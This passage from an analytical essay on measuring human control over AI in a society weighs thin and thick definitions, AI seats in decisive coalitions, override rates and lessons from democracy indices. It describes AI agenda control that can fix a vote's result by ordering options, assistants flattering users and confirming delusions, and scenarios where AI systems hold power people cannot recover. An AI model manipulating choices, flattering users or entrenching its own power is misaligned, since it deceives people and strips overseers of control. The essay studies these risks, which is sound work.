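| A working control loop | Someone senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts, over and over | The council reads only the AI system's summary of residents' surveys |
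| Requisite variety | People have enough capacity, and enough different responses, to deal with whatever gets in their way | Two planning officers have to check thousands of pages a month |
| Goal alignment | The parts of an organisation work towards compatible goals | The system's supplier earns a fee on every office that finds a tenant |

Requisite variety, the least familiar of these, explains how people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. If people flood a court with AI-generated fake evidence, the judges may no longer be able to do their job, even though the AI has no power over the court.

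The control loop and the thin definition both require people to detect a problem, decide and act, but the control loop makes an important addition, goal-setting. Under the thin definition, somebody is assumed to know what a system should be doing, and control depends on whether they can correct it when it does something else. The problem in the town is that residents have no part in deciding what the AI system is for, even though it works exactly as the council intends.

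Chin and colleagues' definition has some awkward results when used in an index, though. If a flood destroyed the town's new flats, residents would have failed to achieve a goal, and their control would fall even if they governed their AI system perfectly. People could also keep a good score by wanting less. In the paper, what counts as plausible and reliable depends on the context and on the people who set the goal. If residents gave up on flats and asked only for a new bus shelter, they would probably get it. Chin and colleagues list giving up after a failure among the ways to lose control, but a coder would notice this only by keeping a record of what people used to want.

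Some social theorists doubt that anyone controls a society. Chin and colleagues discuss a 2025 argument by Watson and Brezovec that outsiders can disturb a social system but never command it. They reply that their own idea of control is very close to the methods Watson and Brezovec recommend instead, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions. An index can be built without settling this dispute, because it requires only the weaker assumption that people in some societies steer events better than people in others.

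### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux take a more formal approach, drawing on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A group of decision-makers is a decisive coalition if it can settle a matter regardless of what everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power by losing any one member. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

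Take a committee with five members that decides by majority vote. Any three members can settle a matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats. (The example is an illustration, not one of Moon and Boudreaux's own.)

| AI members | Minimal coalitions of humans only | Mixed | AI only | Average number of humans in a minimal coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
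| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

Every one of the ten coalitions still includes a human when there are two AI members. Adding a third lets the AI members decide alone, and the two remaining humans can no longer decide anything without an AI's agreement. A coder who tracked only the average in the last column would miss this change, because the average falls by the same 0.6 at every step. The size of the minimal coalitions wouldn't reveal it either, since it is three in every row.

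The second AI seat may matter more than the table suggests. Suppose the two AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike. The three humans can then outvote them only if all three agree. If each human and the AI pair independently had an equal chance of voting yes or no, the AIs would be on the winning side 87.5 percent of the time and any given human 62.5 percent. If one of the humans also approved whatever the AIs recommended, the AIs would in effect have three of the five votes and always win. A coder who only counted the human members would miss both problems.

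Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can erode what they call human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems join the groups that decide, as they do in the table. In AI agenda control, AI systems influence which options people get to consider, which they can do without joining the group that decides. The town's council, and therefore each of its minimal coalitions, is entirely human, but the council never sees a plan for flats.

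Agenda control can work even if every option stays on the list. Suppose that two of the five members rank offices first, then flats, then a park. Two others rank flats first, then the park, then offices, and the fifth ranks the park first, then offices, then flats. Offices would beat flats by three votes to two, flats the park by four to one, and the park offices by three to two. If the committee votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, whichever option enters last will win, as long as everyone votes sincerely. An AI system that only set the order of the votes could therefore choose the result.

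In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people do not know about the options an AI system has left out. A coder could look for it by asking a few people to draft their own options without AI and checking how many of those options the AI system had also offered. It would be a warning sign of agenda control if residents kept proposing flats and the system never did.

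Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and the scope of the AI's authority. Override rates are appealing because many organisations could log them, but the same rate can mean opposite things. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that staff override the system only when it is wrong.

| | Recommendations that are wrong | Errors that staff catch | Override rate | Errors that get through |
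|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% |
| 2030, with a better AI system | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 2030, with inattentive staff | 10% | 16% | 1.6% | 8.4% |

In both versions of 2030, the override rate has fallen to a fifth of its earlier level, but the staff are as careful as ever in one and have more or less stopped checking in the other. Planting errors and measuring how many the staff catch would distinguish the two.

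The model also has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. RAND's interview gives three reasons why people might not recover from it: the AIs in charge would have to agree to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive. To recognise this state, coders would need to check who is in the coalition as well as count minimal coalitions. A five-person committee that requires unanimity also has only one minimal coalition, the whole committee, but nobody on it has lost their influence.

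### What conversations with assistants reveal

*Who's in Charge?* provides data, though on 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI assistant Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, rather than on a whole society. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or act against their own values. Since a transcript rarely shows what someone values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

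Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. An example is the assistant confirming a delusion. In these cases, the assistant seldom invented things and more often flattered users by agreeing with what they already believed. By the study's estimate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

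Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1 percent of those about software, which made up around 40 percent of all use. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message the assistant had written. They found signs involving actions in 0.018 percent of conversations and signs involving beliefs in 0.048 percent. They consider these figures a likely lower bound because people who regret something may never tell the assistant.

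These rates are useful but rough. More than 95 percent of the AI ratings came within one level of a human's rating. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a model could pass it while rating every moderate case as severe. The data cover one week in December and one assistant, made by Anthropic, which employs two of the four researchers.

Even perfect data of this kind would not show whether a society controls its AI. A prisoner can be situationally empowered under the study's definition, as long as she understands her position and acts on her own values. Similarly, an honest assistant might help a resident of the town write exactly what she thinks about flats. Her conversation would show no sign of disempowerment, but the council would still build offices.

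Ratings of individual conversations can also miss influence that matters in aggregate. Suppose an election stands at 50.5 percent to 49.5, and AI assistants gently persuade 1 percent of voters to move from the leading side to the other. The result would flip, although a rater might see nothing wrong in any single conversation. A few dramatic cases of dependence, by contrast, might have no effect on who governs. A control index could use data like these as evidence about how people form their opinions, but not as a substitute for evidence about what institutions do with those opinions.

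### Delegating without losing power

People can also gain influence by handing a great deal of work to AI. Boudreaux says in his interview that in many ways his own agency has grown with AI, because he can now write apps and build simulations. Losing a skill does not necessarily reduce a person's influence either. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of a navigator who forgets how to steer by the stars but has GPS.

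*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests that empowering uses of AI differ from disempowering ones partly in how well people can predict the result. An artist who can picture a piece and then produce it is empowered, while someone who types prompts into an image generator and picks the best result is doing something more like curation. Having many powerful options is not enough to empower someone, as in the post's example of an AI that gives you a remote control for the whole universe without telling you what any of the buttons do.

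A coder could test this by changing what people ask for and checking whether the result changes to match. If the council told its AI system to put cheap flats first and the next three plans were still for offices, the council would have delegated decisions as well as the drafting. If the plans changed as instructed, the coder would have no reason to mark the council down for heavy use of AI, though residents might still have no influence over the council.

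*Why do we need social singularity?* objects more broadly to the idea of a gradual decline. It argues that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, and leaves out the resistance, conflict and changes of mind that have accompanied earlier technologies. People respond to what they believe about AI as well as to what it does. If residents came to think that a machine was running their town, they might vote out the council long before the machine had much power. The paper borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

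This is a fair criticism of any forecast of steady decline, so the index's coders need questions that can record recoveries, such as how many public bodies withdrew an AI system after protests. But the critique rests on historical analogies, which it describes as mainly heuristic, from periods when governments and firms needed people's cooperation. If Forethought is right about strikes, one of the main forms of resistance could weaken just when people have most reason to use it.

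### When AI shapes what people want

Suppose most of the residents now get their local news from AI assistants, which describe office blocks favourably and seldom mention flats. After two years a majority has come to want offices, votes for them and gets them. If somebody had persuaded the residents to want a park, the council would have built one instead. By the definition of meaningful influence, the residents now have plenty of it, because what they want makes a difference. But whoever decides how the assistants describe buildings may have more influence than all the residents together.

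The sociologist Steven Lukes described this kind of power in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He thought the most effective way to control people might be to shape their desires so that they never have a grievance. Critics have long asked how an observer could know what people would "really" want without such influence. No one forms preferences free of influence, and parents, priests, advertisers and newspapers were shaping them long before AI.

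*Who's in Charge?* tries to answer this with authentic values, which it defines as deeper principles that guide a person across many situations and that she has to discover for herself. This works fairly well when someone looks back and says that a message she sent "wasn't me", but badly for lasting changes of mind. Most of the users who had visibly adopted distorted beliefs kept them and expressed no regret. Users who submitted feedback also gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. A coder therefore cannot treat satisfaction or a lack of complaints as evidence that people's values are their own.

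Coders could ask where people's preferences come from instead of judging which ones are authentic. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to different assistants, or to none, and measure whether their opinions move towards what an assistant's supplier wants. They could also check whether the supplier discloses its interests and whether people regularly see other sources. Combining this evidence with evidence on outcomes gives four cases.

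| | Opinions do not follow the AI supplier's wishes | Opinions follow the AI supplier's wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes follow public opinion | The public has influence | The supplier has influence through the public |
| Outcomes ignore public opinion | The public knows what it wants but cannot get it | The supplier shapes opinion, but opinion changes nothing |

Finding no effect in an experiment of this kind would prove little if everyone has used similar assistants for a decade. Volunteers who give theirs up for a month would still hold opinions that the assistants helped to form, and friends who kept theirs would go on influencing them. Finding an effect would be good evidence of a problem, but assistants can also change people's minds by telling them something true, such as that the land by the hospital floods. So the coders would have to look at how an assistant persuaded people as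 well as how many it persuaded.

Lowering the influence score whenever coders suspected manipulation would probably be a mistake, because they would be tempted to suspect it mostly when people wanted things the coders disliked. If the index published the evidence on opinions next to the score, readers could see that a town had moved from the top left of the table to the top right, and decide for themselves how much that matters.

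Some draft indicators for meaningful influence follow, scored from 0 to 4 like those for contestability and exit.

| Question for the coder | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened when most of the public opposed a planned use of AI in a public service? | It went ahead unchanged | The agency dropped or changed it before launch |
| In how many bodies that make major public decisions could AI systems settle a matter without any human's agreement? | Most | None |
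| When people drafted options without AI, how many had the AI system also offered? | Almost none | Almost all |
| When public bodies changed their instructions to an AI system, how often did its output change to match? | Almost never | Almost always |

Someone who holds the liberal conception of democracy would want an exception to the first question. If a majority opposed an AI translation service because they disliked the immigrants who used it, an agency that provided the service anyway might deserve credit for protecting a minority.

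### Deciding who "the people" are

All four questions refer to "the public" or "humans" as if everyone agreed on who they were. In Society A, the humans in control are the members of a small board. Moon and Boudreaux's measures would not identify this as a problem if coders checked only whether each minimal coalition contained a human. The LessWrong post *Human empowerment in an AI society* defines disempowerment broadly enough to include people imposing their will on others. By that definition, a dictator with obedient AI systems would have disempowered everyone else in the country, even though a human was in charge.

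Democracy researchers use the term "demos problem" for the question of who belongs to the people. *Who Are the People?* (Koenig-Archibugi, 2020) sets out five answers from political theory. The last column applies each answer to rules the United States might make for an AI system that Americans built and Kenyans also use.

| Answer | Who belongs | Whose influence would count |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | Whoever has a vote already | American voters |
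| Nationality | People who share a national identity | Americans and Kenyans, each over the AI used in their own country |
| Legal subjection | Everyone who has to obey the rules | Everyone living under the American rules, including foreign residents |
| Coercion | Everyone whom the state coerces | The same people, and foreigners whom the US government threatens with force using the system |
| All-affected | Everyone whose fundamental interests the decision affects | Kenyan users as well, if they depend on the system for something like medical advice |

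The agnostic answer is Schumpeter's. It is the easiest to code because the coder accepts whoever holds power, but for the same reason, a coder using it could not fault Society A. The all-affected answer seems the most natural for a technology that crosses borders so easily. Taken literally, though, it may give nearly everyone a say in nearly everything, as the philosopher Robert Goodin, one of its defenders, has acknowledged.

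The choice of whose influence counts can change a score substantially. V-Dem lowers a country's score if some of its citizens cannot vote, but for independent countries it counts only citizens, and each government decides who they are. Koenig-Archibugi points out that V-Dem's data let researchers mark down a colony for its lack of self-rule but not the country that rules it. In 1950 Belgium scored 0.84 on V-Dem's electoral index, the same as Norway, while Switzerland scored 0.64, mainly because women could not vote. Belgium then ruled the Congo and Ruanda-Urundi. When Koenig-Archibugi counted adults there as part of Belgium's population, the share with the vote fell from 100 to 45 percent and Belgium's score fell to 0.53, below Switzerland's.

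AI could produce many cases like Belgium's. A hypothetical country has 200 million adult citizens, all of whom can vote on its AI rules, and 20 million foreign residents who cannot. Another 580 million adults abroad depend on AI systems that its companies run. The share of people with a vote is 100 percent if only citizens count, 91 percent if everyone who lives under the country's laws counts, and 25 percent if all 800 million people count.

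Companies complicate this further, because they make many of the decisions about AI, but theorists devised the five answers mainly for states. At a company, the shareholders are the people who already have a vote, and sometimes one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta.

### Scoring inclusion inside the index or beside it

An index-maker could build inclusion into the score, for example by multiplying each society's control score by the share of affected people who have a say. Society A's thin score would then fall from 1.0 to almost 0, and no government could advertise its perfect off switch without saying who controls it. Making exclusion this hard to ignore may be reason enough for some people to prefer this method.

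But the index-maker would have to choose one of the five answers and impose it on every reader. The combined score would also be hard to interpret. If the imaginary country scored 0.8 for control, its combined score would be 0.8 if only citizens counted and 0.2 if everyone affected did. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2 could also mean that its off switches had stopped working. And an index based on how many people operate the controls would lower every society's score, because even the most democratic country would give the job of halting an AI system to a few trained people. The important question is whether everyone else can instruct, question and replace those people.

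An index could instead publish inclusion separately. The proposed AI Power Disparity Index, which nobody has yet put into operation, would do much of this by describing the power that groups such as governments, technology companies, universities and civil society have over one another. For each pair, it would record one side's resources, how it uses them, which of the other side's actions it can affect and how strongly, and what each side spends or loses as a result. Its designers doubt that one number could capture a group's total power, so they plan to publish profiles and written explanations alongside the scores. They do not aim for perfect equality, because they think a government should have more power to regulate than a company does.

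The level of detail would be valuable because it would show who was gaining influence at whose expense. But a control index based only on these disparities could miss a loss shared by every group. If governments, companies, universities and the public all lost influence to AI systems at the same rate, the disparities between them might not change. Moon and Boudreaux's measures have the opposite weakness, because they can show AI replacing people in a coalition without showing which people remain. An index would need both kinds of information.

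Koenig-Archibugi recommends giving researchers indicators for each conception of the people, which they can combine according to their own views. This also seems the better approach for a control index. Someone who thinks that only citizens should count could use the same data as someone who thinks that Kenyan users should, and both could see how much their disagreement affected the result. The drawback is that journalists and ministers tend to quote only the headline number. The makers of an index could reduce this problem by always publishing a control score with a statement of whose control it measures. Society A's entry would then read "1.0, held by a board that the public cannot replace".

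## Part of control, or a cause or effect of it?

Suppose a country gives everyone who faces a serious AI decision a right to appeal, and its contestability score rises from 0 to 0.8. If the index is a plain average of stopping, contestability, exit and meaningful influence, the overall score rises by 0.2. A minister announces that appeal rights have increased human control. She may be right, but the higher score is no evidence for it, because the index's makers defined contestability as part of control. The score would have risen by 0.2 even if the appeals had changed nothing else.

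An attribute is constitutive of control if it is part of what being in control means. It is a cause if it helps to bring control about, and an effect if control helps to bring it about. Having three sides is constitutive of being a triangle, while practice is only a cause of playing the piano well. Contestability is constitutive of control under the thick definition but at most a cause under the thin one, because operators can learn from appeals what needs correcting. A researcher with a thin index could test whether countries with better appeals become better at stopping and correcting AI systems. With a thick index, she would first have to remove contestability from the total.

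The thin definition has a smaller version of the same problem. On the illustrative five-point scale for halting, a successful unannounced drill raises the score from 2 to 3. If a study found that organisations that pass drills have higher halting scores, that result would only reflect the scoring rule. To learn whether drills make operators better at stopping AI systems, researchers would need to measure a separate outcome, such as how long operators took to stop a system in a real emergency.

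### Removing one thing overnight

One way to classify a doubtful attribute is to imagine removing it while everything else at first stays the same. The attribute is part of control if people immediately have less control, and a cause if they are only likely to lose control later. Suppose a country's newspapers stop reporting on AI failures. At first, operators can still stop every system, and people can still appeal, leave and vote. They will probably do these things less well once they stop hearing about problems, so press coverage is a cause.

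| Attribute | Under the thin definition | Under the thick definition |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can halt AI systems | Part of control | Part of control |
| People can appeal against AI decisions | Possible cause | Part of control |
| Newspapers report AI failures | Cause | Cause |
| AI causes few accidents | Effect, though luck matters too | Effect, though luck matters too |

The test does not settle whether a right to appeal is part of control, because people disagree about whether control falls as soon as the right is removed. Pettit would say that a benefit claimant immediately loses some control, even if she never meant to appeal, because officials no longer have to worry that she might. An engineer would say that the benefits system is just as controllable as before.

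Democracy researchers have had similar trouble with social conditions. Most of the scholars whom Collier and Levitsky surveyed in *Democracy 'with Adjectives'* left social conditions out of the definition and studied them as causes or consequences of democracy. The political scientist Francisco Weffort wanted the definition to require "some level of social equality", but few others adopted this. His reason was that semi-feudal relations in parts of Brazil left many people unable to use their rights as citizens.

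Guillermo O'Donnell, who had proposed something similar, later found another solution. He accepted that Brazil had a democratic regime after its 1989 presidential election, but denied that it had a democratic state, because the legal system did not protect citizens fairly and equally. This let him keep a narrow definition of a democratic regime and still say what was wrong with Brazil. The same approach works for Society A, which has AI systems under control but is not a society whose people control its AI.

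### When a finding about elections is not about popular control

Readers can easily mistake a finding about one kind of control for a finding about another. In *Defining ‘democracy’*, Ingham and Wiens (2020) show how this can happen even when researchers measure everything accurately. They use three variables: whether a country has competitive elections, how much control its citizens have over political decisions, and how fast its economy grows. They draw two diagrams, in which an arrow means that one variable affects another.

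- In the first diagram, an arrow runs from elections to popular control, and another from popular control to growth. Elections affect growth only by changing how much control citizens have.
- The second diagram has the same two arrows and a third that runs directly from elections to growth.

Suppose the conventional wisdom is that popular control slows growth, and a well-designed study finds that competitive elections speed it up. The conventional wisdom is wrong if the first diagram is correct and elections give citizens more control, but it could still be right if the second diagram is correct. To use invented numbers, suppose elections add one unit of popular control, which lowers growth by 0.5 percentage points, but also raise growth directly by 1.5 points. The study would correctly find that elections raise growth by 1 point, even though popular control slows it.

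Even if every country with competitive elections had popular control and no other country did, the study could not show which of the two caused the growth. The researcher would still need an argument that the first diagram is the right one.

Ingham and Wiens find this gap in *Democracy and Development*, the study by Przeworski and his colleagues. Earlier writers had claimed that democracy discourages investment. Przeworski's group compared countries with and without contested elections, found no difference in their rates of investment, and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim. But the earlier writers were worried about citizens' influence over economic policy. Two of the articles the book cites do not mention elections or voters. One, from 1959, warned that trade unions and labour parties might win workers a larger share of national income and leave less for investment.

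Przeworski's group could have replied that elections affect investment only by giving citizens influence, as in the first diagram. But they had defended their electoral definition partly by doubting that elections give citizens much influence. Ingham and Wiens claim only that the book's conclusion needs an assumption about causes that Przeworski's group never defended, not that the conclusion is false.

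They make the same complaint about a 2019 study by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, which found that democracy causes growth and presented this as an answer to doubts going back to Plato and Aristotle. Those philosophers worried about ordinary people holding office, as in Athens, where every citizen could attend the assembly and a lottery filled the council. This complaint seems less damaging than the one about Przeworski, because the study is still evidence against the modern view that elections are bad for growth, even if Plato objected to something else.

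### The same diagrams for AI

Ingham and Wiens's argument, though not about AI, still works if "humans can stop AI" replaces competitive elections and "people control what AI does to their lives" replaces popular control. Suppose the outcome is how fast hospitals adopt AI, and many administrators believe that giving patients control slows adoption because patients will object. A researcher with a thin index then finds that hospitals adopt AI faster in countries where operators can reliably stop it.

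If the ability to stop an AI affects adoption only by giving patients control, the administrators are wrong that patients' control slows adoption. But a reliable off switch might also lower a hospital's insurance premiums, leading managers to buy more AI whatever patients think of it. The finding would then reflect the lower premiums, and patients' control might still slow adoption. An effect that bypasses patients' control is hard to rule out for AI because the switch usually belongs to the operator.

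In Society A, a greater ability to stop AI systems may not give people more control. If the board could halt systems twice as fast, the woman with the rejected loan would still have no more say than before. Anyone who presents a thin index as a measure of ordinary people's power is assuming that being able to stop systems increases those people's control.

People could make the opposite mistake with a thick index. If countries with higher thick scores have fewer AI accidents, a government might conclude that it should spend more on shutdown equipment, even if that equipment had no effect and accidents were rarer because appeals had exposed faults early. Researchers would learn most by comparing places that differ in only one attribute, such as two similar cities that adopt the same shutdown procedure when only one of them also introduces appeals.

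### Staying on topic

The makers of an index can't avoid these problems just by announcing what they mean by "control" and sticking to it. Ingham and Wiens show why with two absurd definitions of democracy. One calls a country democratic if its chief executive is a Libra. This would be extremely easy to code, but it fails because star signs explain nothing about politics. The other, the "kindergartener's definition", calls a country democratic if it does not have competitive elections. It is as easy to code as the usual electoral definition and explains exactly as much, because it only swaps the labels. It fails because nobody else uses "democracy" that way.

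They also propose a test they call topic continuity. Other things being equal, a definition is better if it lets researchers investigate the same topic as the people they are answering. People can share a topic without sharing a definition. People once defined whales as large fish and now define them as large sea mammals, but they would always have pointed to the same animals. They call such agreed examples anchor cases. In an imaginary conversation, Poppy considers classical Athens an obvious democracy. Minnie, who uses an electoral definition, agrees that Athenian citizens had a great deal of control but denies that Athens was democratic. Poppy can fairly complain that Minnie has changed the subject.

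Disagreement about a borderline case such as Botswana would prove much less, because people who share a topic often disagree at its edges. Real countries are also awkward anchor cases. A researcher who hopes to show that democracy makes countries rich might classify Liberia as undemocratic because it is poor. Ingham and Wiens therefore prefer invented countries, where the researcher decides exactly what varies, and they offer these four.

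| Invented country | Verdict under most electoral definitions |
|---|---|
| All adult citizens can vote directly on legislation | Not a democracy |
| A lottery chooses the legislators from all adult citizens | Not a democracy |
| Elections are competitive, but only the richest half of male citizens can vote | Democracy |
| Elections are free and fair, but a private association legally pays every elected official to follow its instructions | Democracy |

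The paper offers no survey to support its prediction that most people will find all four verdicts deeply counterintuitive. In *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy*, Chu, Williamson and Yeung asked 6,150 people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States to judge how democratic hypothetical countries were. Respondents gave most weight to free and fair elections and to civil liberties, and less to good social and economic outcomes. These results support the idea that people judge invented cases fairly consistently. They also suggest that elections are closer to the ordinary meaning of democracy than Poppy's devotion to Athens might imply.

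### What each side must accept

Societies A and C can serve as anchor cases for control. The thin definition implies that A is fully under human control, although almost everyone there is powerless, and that C has very little human control, although its people vote on where AI may be used. The thick definition, if its parts are averaged, implies that C has more human control than A, although nobody in C can reliably stop the largest systems.

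These two societies differ in all four attributes, so a strong reaction to either does not show which attribute caused it. The cases below change one thing at a time.

| Invented case | Thin definition | Thick definition (plain average) |
|---|---|---|
| Society A, but voters can replace the board | Same control as Society A | More control than Society A |
| Society C, but one executive can stop any AI system | Same control as Society A | Far more control than Society A |
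| Society C, but nobody can stop any AI system at all | No control | Still more control than Society A |

Most people would probably think it matters whether voters can dismiss the board, so the first row is a problem for thin definitions. The last row is a bigger problem for thick definitions, because a society that cannot stop any AI system seems a poor example of human control, even if it has a good complaints office.

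A defender of the thin definition could answer that "human control" contrasts humans with machines, and that humans are firmly in charge of Society A. Those humans are a small and unaccountable group, but words such as "oligarchy" already describe that. This answer is good in a debate about runaway AI systems, where the typical anchor case is a system that will not stop, but poor in a debate about gradual disempowerment, where many people want to know whether ordinary citizens still matter.

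*Popular Rule in Schumpeter's Democracy* (Ingham 2016) offers another possible answer, arguing that the people may control policy even if citizens are apathetic and have no definite opinions about it. By analogy, voters could control AI through an elected board without thinking much about AI. This helps with the first row of the table but not with Society A itself, where the public has no part in the board. It also makes the thin definition less simple, because coders would have to check whether voters can really replace the board.

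Defenders of the thick definition could say that stopping is one power among several and that C's people have plenty of the others. A better answer is that some attributes mean little without another. Collier and Adcock describe researchers who argue that elections are not genuinely competitive if the government violates civil liberties. On this view, a country that violates civil liberties gets no credit for its elections. Defenders of a thick definition could similarly argue that a vote about an AI system gives people no control over it if nobody can make the system comply.

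This would cancel C's votes about its largest systems, but not its appeals against ordinary lending models, which the banks can correct. Collier and Adcock also want researchers to look for cases where a missing attribute does not cancel the others. Their example is elected presidents in new democracies who governed largely by decree. Many scholars considered whether the weak checks on these presidents cancelled their democratic status and decided they did not. Society A's off switch seems to be another such case, because it works whether or not anyone can appeal. The ability to stop a system may therefore deserve a special place even in a thick definition. Appeals and votes about a system can become meaningless if nobody can stop it, but an off switch still provides control without appeals, though it gives that control to the wrong people.

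Ingham and Wiens would let the people in the relevant debate decide which verdicts are unacceptable. For AI, that might mean safety engineers in one debate and benefit claimants in another. Their judgements may be less settled than judgements about democracy, because people have debated human control of AI for much less time. Researchers could test this with a survey like the one by Chu and colleagues, asking people to rate invented societies that differ in one attribute.

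An index-maker could also change the topic on purpose, because ordinary talk about control is too vague to measure. Ingham and Wiens accept that this is sometimes right, but think it should be a last resort and that the new topic should usually get a new name. Dahl chose such a name when he used "polyarchy". A thin index called the "AI Shutdown Capability Index" would avoid most objections about Society A. If its makers insisted on the name "human control" because more people would read it, they would be relying on the wider meaning they had left out.

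### Naming what is missing

Democracy researchers also deal with cases that partly fit a concept by using a more general one with fewer attributes. This is the usual way to avoid what *Democracy ‘with Adjectives’* calls "conceptual stretching", or applying a concept to cases that do not meet its definition. For example, "electoral regime" covers both Spain and Guatemala in the 1990s without implying that either was fully democratic, but it hides the difference between them.

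A diminished subtype, such as "limited-suffrage democracy" or "illiberal democracy", avoids both problems by naming the attribute that a case lacks. A classical subtype, such as "parliamentary democracy", is instead a full democracy of a particular kind. Under the thick definition, Society A has "control without public say" and Society C has "control without a reliable stop". A reader learns more from these labels than from two numbers, and neither label implies that the society fully meets the definition.

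The labels do not settle which definition to use, because a subtype is only diminished by comparison with some fuller concept. Under the thin definition, Society A lacks nothing. There can also be too many labels. Collier and Levitsky found more than 550 in the research on democracy, many times the number of countries it covered. For one period of Colombian history, scholars had used at least seven, including "restricted", "controlled" and "oligarchical" democracy. Another scholar eventually abandoned these and called the country an "inclusionary authoritarian regime". If nobody in Society C could stop any AI system, it would probably be clearer to say that its people had rights but no control than to invent another kind of control.

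A researcher who dislikes how a definition classifies a country can also add a requirement that others had taken for granted. Effective power to govern entered definitions of democracy this way. But the researcher may end up changing the definition for every odd case, which Collier and Levitsky call "definitional gerrymandering". The makers of a control index would be tempted to do this whenever a government they distrusted scored high. They could guard against it by testing a new requirement on invented societies before checking how it changes the scores of real ones.

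### Choosing by purpose

Collier and Adcock advise researchers to match the measure to the goals of their research. Their article assumes an electoral definition, but the advice can also help in choosing between thin and thick definitions. The table applies this advice to three uses of a control index.

| Use | Definition | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm | Thin | Cutoffs that trigger a response |
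| A long-run trend | Thick, with each part visible | Graded, by a standard that stays the same |
| Research on causes | Whichever attribute the theory is about | Separate scores for each attribute |

An alarm needs a cutoff that determines when it goes off. Collier and Adcock similarly observe that researchers can date a transition to democracy only if they say where democracy begins. The thin definition suits an alarm because people can act on it quickly. An alarm based on a broader definition might go off because exit had become expensive, which matters but does not call for the same emergency response.

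Setting the cutoff requires a value judgement. When O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter studied the transitions of the 1980s, they took free elections, universal suffrage and civil liberties as a realistic target, knowing that others wanted to aim higher or lower. The designers of an alarm would have to decide how many failed shutdowns are too many. They could use several cutoffs, such as a warning when 5 percent of the largest systems fail their drills and an emergency at 20 percent. Collier and Adcock strongly endorse reporting results under alternative thresholds.

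Measuring a trend requires gradations to show a slow decline, and the thick definition to register the loss of Society A's courts and votes. It also requires a fixed standard, because expectations change. Some democracy researchers judge each country by the norms of its time, so a 19th-century country could count as fully democratic without universal suffrage. That is reasonable for comparing countries across two centuries, but it would defeat the purpose of an index of gradual disempowerment. If hardly anyone in 2040 expects to reach a human official, coders who applied the norms of 2040 would record no loss. They should keep the original standard, and if they have to change it, they should rescore the earlier years.

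A single thick total is usually unsuitable for research on causes, since it may include the cause that the researcher wants to study. Some theories also require a measure of control as non-experts understand it. Collier and Adcock discuss the theory that democracies rarely fight each other because each recognises the other as democratic. Someone testing it needs to know which countries the leaders involved regarded as democracies. Similarly, a study of why people protest against AI should measure how much control the protesters think they have.

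### Whether findings survive a change of index

Researchers often assume that they can use any well-known democracy index, because the indices agree closely about most countries. Casper and Tufis's *Correlation Versus Interchangeability* (2003) tested this with a model of democratization in more than 120 countries from 1951 to 1992. Some of the model's findings held up across different indices, periods and levels of development, but most did not, even though the indices were highly correlated.

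Part of their evidence is less bleak. *Example Analysis*, a tutorial for scores that combine many democracy measures, reproduces their results for 1975 to 1992 in a table showing which of nine predictors had a statistically significant relationship with each of three indices. One of them, the Vanhanen index, is based on party competition and voter turnout.

| Predictor | Polity IV | Vanhanen | Freedom House |
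|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person, economic growth, primary education, parliamentary government, party fragmentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trade openness | Yes | No | No |
| Presidential government | No | No | Yes |
| Inflation, secondary education | No | No | No |

For seven of the nine predictors, the choice of index did not change the conclusion. Much of the instability Casper and Tufis found must therefore have come from other periods or from changes in the group of countries. Even the two disagreements may be small. The estimated effect of trade openness was negative with all three indices, but precise enough to be statistically significant with only one.

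A result can fail to hold even when indices agree. Economic growth was significant on all three indices, but not after the tutorial accounted for uncertainty in the combined democracy scores. *Does the Choice of Democracy Measure Matter?* (2013) found that results differed greatly between Freedom House and Polity IV.

A high correlation can hide these differences because it mostly reflects the large gaps between countries such as Norway and North Korea. Two indices can have similar scores for those countries but differ on how much a single country has changed. Between 2010 and 2018, V-Dem and Freedom House recorded a sharp decline in Hungary, while Polity kept the country at the top of its scale. Anyone studying the causes of democratic decline would have reached different conclusions about Hungary depending on which index they used.

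Thin and thick control indices could disagree much more than these, since they rank societies A, B and C in opposite orders. Researchers should therefore expect some findings to hold under only one definition. Such findings could be useful. For example, if shutdown laws were associated with higher scores for stopping but lower scores for contestability, researchers could investigate whether the laws had made it harder for people to appeal.

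## Combining the parts into a score

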